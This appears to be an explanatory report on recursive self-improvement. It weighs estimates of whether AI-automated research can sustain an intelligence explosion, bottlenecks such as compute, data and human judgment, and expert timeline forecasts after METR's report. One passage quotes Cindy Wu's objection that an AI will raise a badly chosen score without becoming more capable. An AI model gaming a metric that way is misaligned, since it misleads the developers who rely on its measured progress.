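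They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points as doubling training compute, which data from Epoch AI suggest is about 4.5. With r at 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point (continuously compounded, which is nearer 17% in ordinary percentages). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

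They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Their baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The calculation is slightly mismatched because it combines Opus 4.8's score with a survey about Mythos Preview.

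Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes this comparison and describes it as very unlikely to hold. If the true uplift is 2.5, as Kwa (2026) estimated for coding agents, the gain per point falls to about 6%. Labour is only part of research effort, so applying Greenblatt's rough exponent of 0.55 lowers the gain further, to about 3%, or a fifth of what the condition requires.

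An average also doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points made researchers only 1.2 times as productive. For the total to reach four times, the last eight must have multiplied productivity by 3.3, which is about 15% per point and right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So 9% is probably too high as an average for the whole period, but it could be too low for the last few months.

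They also describe a method that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. If a company spends its research budget well, the share it spends on an input shows how much that input matters. When 10% of the budget pays for running AI agents, 1% more agents should add about 0.1% to research effort. By older estimates, one extra ECI point has the same effect as 15% to 30% more agents. At a 10% share, one point would then add 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which is a tenth to a fifth of what the condition requires. The 10% is only an example, because the laboratories don't publish the real share.

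Naam's main estimate is that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The table compares this with the other calculations when r is 1.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop (above 1 is self-sustaining) |
|---|---|
| AI makes staff 4 times as productive, and labour is all of research effort | 0.56 |
| The same, but 2.5 times as productive | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times as productive, and compute also matters | 0.20 |
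| 10% of research spending goes to AI agents | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Naam's estimate | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| All research spending goes to AI agents | 1 to 2 |

The sceptical estimate and the more hopeful one are therefore closer than they look. Starting from the 9% and making two reasonable corrections gives a figure at the edge of Naam's range. The last row is also roughly Eth and Davidson's starting point, since they ask what happens once AI does everything, so someone can agree with Naam about September 2026 and with Eth and Davidson about a later year.

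These figures all rise or fall with r. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the loop in the top row has a strength of 1.2, enough to sustain itself. The loop in the third row would still reach only about 0.4. The evidence that the loop was too weak in September 2026 is fairly good, because its strength exceeds 1 only if several inputs have favourable values at once, but the evidence on how far short it fell is poor.

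Meeting the condition once would not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that step a hundred times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can help with the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect the spurts to come first in work that a computer can check easily, such as making a model run faster, and later in work like designing a new kind of network.

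### Adding money to the loop

All of these calculations hold the number of chips constant, but better AI also brings in money to buy more chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek include this effect in a model of the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They find that automated research can overcome diminishing returns in two ways. Progress in one field can make research in others more productive, and higher economic output can pay for more research.

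In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops add up, and they must total 1 for the feedback to sustain itself. A research loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from the loops that run through money, and one of 0.2 would need 0.8. The loops through money are harder to measure. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as on what the models can do. AI's effect on the wider economy was still small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

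This loop is also slower, because companies have to build data centres and chip factories before the money leads to more research. It could sustain a years-long acceleration that software alone could not, but it can't produce the takeoff in weeks or months that people usually mean by an explosion.

### What METR's finding changes

Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration on 15 September 2026, and Naam published his on 27 September. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast came out on 5 November, so neither could use it. The estimate is relevant to all but one of the inputs.

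The most direct effect is on the growth of algorithmic efficiency. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so in this model efficiency must account for all of the acceleration. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year while training compute grew 4.5-fold, the middle of the long-run range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, for a combined growth of 13.5-fold a year. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in compute, efficiency would have to improve about 31-fold a year. For scores to rise 1.3 times as fast, METR's low figure, it would have to improve about 7-fold.

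A thirty-one-fold gain is three times the highest published estimate, which is reason to suspect that something else contributed. Better training data would count as efficiency here, as would any error in the index or an unusually slow baseline. But even the low figure is more than double the threefold gain at which r equals 1.

That doesn't mean r has doubled, because research effort has grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort at Anthropic rose as steeply as efficiency, r hasn't changed. The simple formula for r also assumes steady growth, so it is less reliable during the kind of acceleration METR found.

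The most important input is how much research effort rises with capability, and METR's report has only the Slack polls on this, which METR considered very weak evidence. A 12-fold uplift spread over 16 ECI points would put the average gain per point right at the 15% threshold. But the newest internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower that average. The doubling since Mythos 5 would put the recent gain above the threshold, before any correction for compute, if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5 and the staff were right about their own productivity. METR's redactions make this impossible to check.

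Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in staff and chips. METR's main result can't show whether it would, because Anthropic was also hiring people and buying chips throughout. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some sceptics made a similar point about METR's study, saying that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues list what laboratories could publish to help answer the question, including how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

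Zvi writes that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines, though he changed his own only slightly. He also writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. No one who estimated the strength of the loop appears to have published a new figure since the report. Naam had written in October that people should keep updating his conclusion as the data change, and Cunningham and colleagues had already said that their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

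## What could slow or stop the process?

A self-sustaining feedback loop can still weaken later if the research runs short of something it needs. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in October 2026, but the laboratory was then moving about twice as fast as before. Some limits may appear only at ten or a hundred times the old pace.

### The work that people still do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 90% of the work and does it ten times as fast. The AI's part falls from 90 days to 9, but the people's part still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and goes 5.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those 10 days, so the project could never go more than 10 times as fast.

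If the AI worked a hundred times as fast as people, the project would take 10.9 days. Doubling the AI's speed again would save less than half a day, while halving the time people spend on their part would save almost five days. The last few percent of the work therefore matter a great deal and may be the hardest to automate.

The remaining work is largely judgment, such as choosing problems and recognising dead ends. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to think that judgment is hard to teach. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but his model, which used circular orbits, made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one. A training process that rewarded only accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's model. Patel thinks Copernicus's idea survived through a mixture of judgment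 and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to write down, let alone turn into a training method.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI research as ordinary work, consisting largely of optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces. Much of this is software engineering. That is a good reason to expect AI to take over most of the work, but the example above shows that the small part left over can matter a lot.

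A better reply is that laboratories can replace some judgment with more attempts. An AI that guesses worse than a person but tries twenty ideas in the time the person tries one may still find a good idea sooner. Anthropic's test of research decisions suggested that AI judgment is also improving. But trying twenty ideas takes about twenty times as many experiments as trying one, and those experiments need computers.

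### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If automated researchers multiply the amount of thinking while the number of computers stays the same, progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for the experiments they lack the computing power to run.

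Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research effort R, with thinking L and experimental compute E given equal weight, is:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

When σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits research effort. When σ is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L times E.) The table shows how research effort changes when thinking increases but experimental compute doesn't.

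| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with 10 times the thinking | Effort with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

In the top row, effort can at most double, no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory runs. In the bottom row, experiments are hardly a bottleneck.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test which row is right by examining how laboratories' use of researchers and compute varied with the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. The data are poor, and nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the final models do. Experiments will become more expensive with each generation of models unless trials on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones.

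Past growth may also be too even to settle the question, because laboratories' staff and the stock of chips grew at broadly similar rates and the ratio between them changed slowly. The rows of the table differ by a factor of about two when thinking rises tenfold, but by more than a hundred when it rises a thousandfold. No laboratory has been in the thousandfold case with people alone.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though a laboratory could reduce the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest method is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

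Naam compares two figures from OpenAI's data. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This gap is consistent with a shortage of experimental compute but doesn't prove one, since many of those tokens went to coding and monitoring, and the additional thinking may have made each experiment more useful.

AI could also get more out of the available compute by designing smaller experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. Any estimate of how much this would help is a guess. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown doubts that teams of agents will soon make AI research a hundred times as fast, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

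### Chips, power and money

Better algorithms may be worth little without bigger computers to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs and done less for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

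Suppose T is 10. Improving A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. In such a world, automated researchers could produce many excellent algorithms, but these wouldn't raise capability until the chips they needed were available.

A more hopeful explanation of the same history is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount of compute, but nobody knows how many they would find.

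Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which can't continue indefinitely. For example, if spending on AI computing were 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of world output in just over four years, unless output itself grew very fast. The price of compute could rise too. In his newsletter, Jack Clark points to Patel's argument that AI's demand for computers could raise the price at least tenfold. At ten times the price, a fixed budget would buy a tenth as many experiments.

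Local opposition also slows construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after local pushback in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. They also think the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, after its earlier hands-off approach, is a reason to give political barriers more weight.

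Shortages of power and money are a better argument against an acceleration lasting several years than against a short one. A laboratory that already has its chips could improve its software for a year without building another data centre.

### Why a million copies are not a million researchers

Computers can run many copies of the same AI, which is one reason people expect automated research to be powerful. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought says that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. The article compares replacing them with millions of AI researchers to moving all AI research from a single family to a city the size of New York.

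In a follow-up essay, Naam asks how much each added copy contributes. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power of 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, going from 100,000 agents to a million adds only as much as going from one to ten. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse when the goal is to solve harder problems. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

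Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. When all groups had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in the 88-hour run that it says solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Brown, who works on getting agents to cooperate, said he would give the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive.

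Ord's estimate is more favourable to large teams. He puts λ, the exponent for duplicated work in the growth model, between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, a million agents get through as much work as 1,000 to 16,000 would if they never duplicated anything, which is a small fraction of a million but still a very large research staff.

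Ord's figure measures how much sooner a team finishes, while Naam mainly asks whether it can solve problems that a smaller team couldn't. Speed can still be valuable in AI research, because a team that runs more experiments in the same time gets a better model sooner, and the next team uses that model. Naam's evidence is more damaging if progress depends, as he thinks it probably does, on ideas that none of the agents would have however long they worked.

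The evidence may also change as developers learn to train agents together. In September 2026, researchers from Microsoft and UC Berkeley published tests in which teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time. The team also finished one task that the single agents could not. Teams helped most on long tasks where progress could be checked along the way, which describes a lot of AI research.

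*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that there is much left to try, since almost nobody has applied a century of research on human organisations to AI reasoning. But agents may not need that research. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a management teacher who had expected that people would need to organise AI teams carefully now says this was wrong, because agents have learned to organise work themselves.

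### Data for work that nobody can check cheaply

AI can produce its own training data when a computer can check the answers. For example, it can write many mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep the solutions that pass. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* discusses what happens in fields without such a check, and describes a disagreement between Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI.

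Davidson expects AI researchers to find a learning method that needs far fewer examples. Humans already learn this way. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. An AI with such a method could learn law or drug discovery from a small amount of real data. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson thinks the market will supply the data they need.

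Reed replies that in many cases the data doesn't exist. AI research itself draws on skills that people learn by doing, such as coordinating dozens of research projects or running a huge computing cluster, and much of what they know has never been written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he expects that collecting enough recordings would take months and that the first attempt to train on them would fail. He thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

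Reed's point holds even if Davidson is right about learning methods. An AI that can learn a job from ten examples still needs those examples and some way to find out whether it did the job well. But Reed is describing a delay. If collecting the data takes months for each field, AI would reach different kinds of work at different times, and companies could collect data for many fields at once.

How much this slows AI research depends on who can improve the data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers do without being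 experts in other fields. An AI that could replace those researchers could presumably do this work too.

However, the study covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers can gain from filtering only once. Later training often relies on exercises that specialists have to write. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such exercises for AI developers, told Transformer that there are only so many top security testers he can hire, and that rushing just produces "slop".

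### Are language models the wrong kind of system?

Some critics doubt that any amount of chips or data would be enough. In September 2026, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still rejected large language models as a route to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (May 2025), criticised a widely read story about an imminent intelligence explosion for asserting without argument that superhuman AI would have an enormous impact.

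The mathematical results of 2026 have made it hard to defend an older version of this criticism, that language models only repeat what they have read, and some sceptics have abandoned it. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, by Cosma Shalizi and a co-author, rejects both the idea that models are parrots and the idea that they are becoming gods. The essay distinguishes the knowledge people have written down from the human intelligence that produced it, and describes a language model as an animated version of that written knowledge. Such a system can make discoveries by combining ideas from distant fields, as human mathematicians often do. On this view, it would struggle when a problem needs an idea that nobody has written down.

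Current models also don't learn much from their own work. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* explains that an agent's memory is mostly a collection of text files that software inserts at the right moment. An agent that spends a month on a failed approach keeps notes about it but doesn't develop better instincts, as a human researcher would. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Pathways AI adds that developers have put great effort into making trial-and-error training work on tasks that aren't easy to check, so far without large gains.

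Together, these weaknesses make a serious case against an explosion. Automated researchers will be best at improving whatever they can measure. If learning on the job requires a new kind of system, inventing it may be the kind of research that is hardest to measure. Reed thinks even a very good automated researcher would be relatively poor at finding such new approaches. The loop could then make language models cheaper and better at tests for years without producing a system that learns as people do.

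### Patel's reply from mathematics

Patel used to make part of this case. Transformer quotes him as suspecting that models would need "mind-stretching" amounts of expert demonstrations in every field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel explains why he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Patel's main evidence is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Patel quotes Ord's warning that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

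He argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they often value a new concept more than the answer to a particular question. AI laboratories mainly want methods that work, and they can use a better training method without understanding why it is better. Much of the progress could therefore come from persistently trying combinations of known ideas, which AI does very well.

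Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Its central technique, attention, was already known, so this major advance didn't need an entirely new idea. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. But the right combination of techniques is easier to see afterwards. In 2015 the transformer would have been one of a great many plausible designs, and researchers would have had to train models to find out which worked.

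Cindy Wu objected on X that deciding what to measure is most of the difficulty, because an AI will find ways to raise a badly chosen score without becoming more capable. In his response of 24 November, Patel offers several measures that he thinks would capture general progress, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that good learning methods tend to work on many kinds of tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it also generates images well.

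These measures answer part of Wu's objection, since it would be hard to fake quick mastery of games that nobody has seen before. But they take much more computation than checking a proof. A computer can check a formal proof without training anything, but a laboratory has to train a model with a new learning method to find out whether the method makes it better at unfamiliar games. The comparison with mathematics therefore supports Patel's claim that AI can learn to do this research well, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the research would go.

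Patel's estimate of the pace has the same weakness. In a passage quoted by the blog Noahpinion, he expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human, because it works about ten times as fast and never stops. By Greenblatt's rough formula, a 50-fold gain in labour would make a laboratory about 8.6 times as fast if compute stayed constant. Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took a little over six years. A laboratory 8.6 times as fast would need about nine months, which fits within his year. But training compute also grew rapidly during those six years, and faster researchers can't make chip factories deliver several years' worth of growth in nine months.

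Patel concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything and lack basic learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. He agrees with the critics that something important is missing, but he expects automated researchers to find it because progress towards it will be measurable. He is probably right if small experiments can show that an AI is getting better at learning. If the benefit appears only in very large models, or after months of work in a real job, the search will be much slower.

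### A spurt, or progress in only some fields

The feedback could also become self-sustaining for a time and still fall short of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurt, in which AI improves only some parts of training, shows how quickly this could happen. If two steps both use compute, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

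Suppose training has two steps that initially use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the second. At first, making that step 1% more efficient makes training as a whole about 0.5% more efficient. Once the step is ten times as efficient, it accounts for only 9% of the remaining compute, so another 1% gain adds just 0.09%. The feedback weakens in proportion. A feedback loop with a strength of 1.5 would drop to 1, the minimum for sustaining itself, once the second step was twice as efficient. Training as a whole would then be only a third more efficient than at the start.

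A spurt can also end because a component is nearly as good as it can get. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. A new spurt can begin whenever AI learns to improve another component. From the outside, its first months could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

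In the other partial outcome, the acceleration lasts but is narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. Suppose the research loop has a total strength of 1.2, which is above 1, so algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating. Suppose also that each 1% gain in efficiency makes broad abilities 0.5% less responsive to further gains, perhaps because data for other kinds of work is scarce. The total for broad abilities is then 1.2 minus 0.5, or 0.7. Because this is below 1, progress in most other work slows down even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

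Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field. AI could solve old mathematical puzzles and find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. They say this pattern might end if a system that was only trying to improve its benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn efficiently while in use, the ability that Patel and his critics agree is missing.

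### Slow adoption

Even AI with broad abilities won't change much outside the laboratory until people use it there. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as something that people and institutions adapt to over time. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan stresses that real-world use depends on many things besides capability, and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

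Narayanan doesn't claim this rules out an explosion. He says people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, and that the framework holds unless something like it causes a sharp break. Slow adoption would mainly weaken the parts of the loop that run through the economy. Companies that sell less AI have less money for chips and learn less about the jobs their models can't yet do. Cunningham and colleagues think even minor obstacles to deployment would slow the growth of revenue and compute.

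Adoption may not stay slow. Noahpinion cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines to argue that a technology often spreads quickly through an industry once it is useful enough to pay for itself. Economy-wide statistics could then show gradual change while individual industries changed within a few years. AI research has been one of the first industries to change, and a laboratory can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or law firms to buy them.

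## When do experts expect it, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

In 2026, forecasts for AI that can take over AI research, or do most other work, ranged from early 2027 to the middle of the century. The earliest dates came from a small group of specialists who revised their forecasts in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The later dates came from larger panels and surveys, all of which predate METR's report. The groups disagree about timing, but they are also forecasting different events.

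### The forecasts side by side

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

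In September, before the METR report came out, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. In November, after the report, he told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026) that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. Zvi, who had read the same report, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

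Surveys cover many more people. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of its latest survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) questioned a panel of AI experts and also superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Metaculus, a public forecasting website, collects predictions continuously. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

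| Date of forecast | Who | Event | Condition | Forecast | METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers, via Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | Even odds by 2042 | Before |
| December 2024 | The same survey | Machines can do every occupation | The same | Even odds by 2098 | Before |
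| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | Before |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 | Before |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | First general AI system | None | October 2032 | Before |
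| September 2026 | Christiano | Full automation of AI research | None | Several months to several years | Before |
| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers, via Playtech | AI helps build a better version of itself, which continues with little human help | None | 26% already, 21% within two years, 35% in 3 to 25 years | Before |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | After |
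| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | The same | 35–65% before 2028 | After |
| November 2026 | Christiano, via Patel | Superintelligence | No slowdown | About one in three within a year | After |
| November 2026 | Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Nobody slows development down | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | After |

### How much of the gap is only wording

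The first two rows show how much a question's wording can affect the forecast. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts found an even larger gap in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

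Changing the wording of the question moved the date by more than twice the 23-year gap between 2027 and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050. If two surveys with different questions produce dates ten or twenty years apart, that alone doesn't show that their respondents disagree.

Even forecasts of roughly the same event differ by about two decades. The panel's event and the AI Futures Project's second one both cover almost all non-physical work. The AI Futures Project sets the bar higher, if anything, because its AI must beat the top experts, not just 90% of professionals. Yet its members give that event a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's median is 2050.

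Timing explains little of this. In a post that Zvi quotes, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that METR's report had moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. If the panel's experts had also moved their date three years earlier, it would still be 2047.

The forecast dates also depend on their conditions. Someone who expects governments to halt AI development could accept all the AI Futures Project's reasoning and still expect a much later date. The panel's date would also be later than 2050 without its condition, because its median expert gave only an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100.

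Even so, most of the two-decade gap seems to reflect real disagreement. The panel's experts probably expect some obstacles to persist, such as scarce computing power or work that is hard to check, while the AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to overcome them within a year or so.

The Cybernews result probably has more to do with wording. About a quarter of the researchers said recursive self-improvement already exists, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have AI that improves itself with little human help. Many who said so may have meant only that AI now helps with AI research.

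### How fast would takeoff be?

Most of these forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, not what happens next. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 299 researchers about a version of the intelligence explosion argument in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Of these researchers, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it was unlikely.

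AI Impacts told other respondents to assume that machines could already do every task. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the chances were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So the typical researcher in October 2023 expected a slow takeoff. AI systems could do far less research then, so these researchers might answer differently now.

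The blogger Scott Alexander expects a faster takeoff. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he estimates the time between AI that can handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outclasses the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year, 50% less than four years, and 75% less than ten. Someone with these views could expect human-level AI very soon and still think people will probably have years to adjust before AI far surpasses them.

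### How one report moved a forecast by years

METR's two main figures were a doubling in the pace of progress and an AI share of perhaps 80% in that speed-up. The AI Futures Project used them to estimate that AI alone had sped progress up to about 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, that of its leader Daniel Kokotajlo, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

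Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
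| Run the group's full model many times and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The results agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it appears because the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures, including staff reports of productivity and Claude's ratings. If the total speed-up were 1.3 times, METR's low figure, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, slightly more than the 1.2 that the AI Futures Project uses for May 2026.

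The February 2027 date is also questionable because the model behind it gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened. The model may well be wrong, and keeping only the runs that matched what happened doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They were right to move their dates earlier after such a surprise, but the evidence doesn't support a forecast precise to the month.

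The group's earlier forecasts moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date moved partly because time horizons had grown faster than the group expected, and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one.

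That change shows how much these forecasts depend on judgment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. They began using a second measure, how much AI speeds up engineers, and their forecast dates became only slightly earlier. METR's report three months later moved those dates much more.

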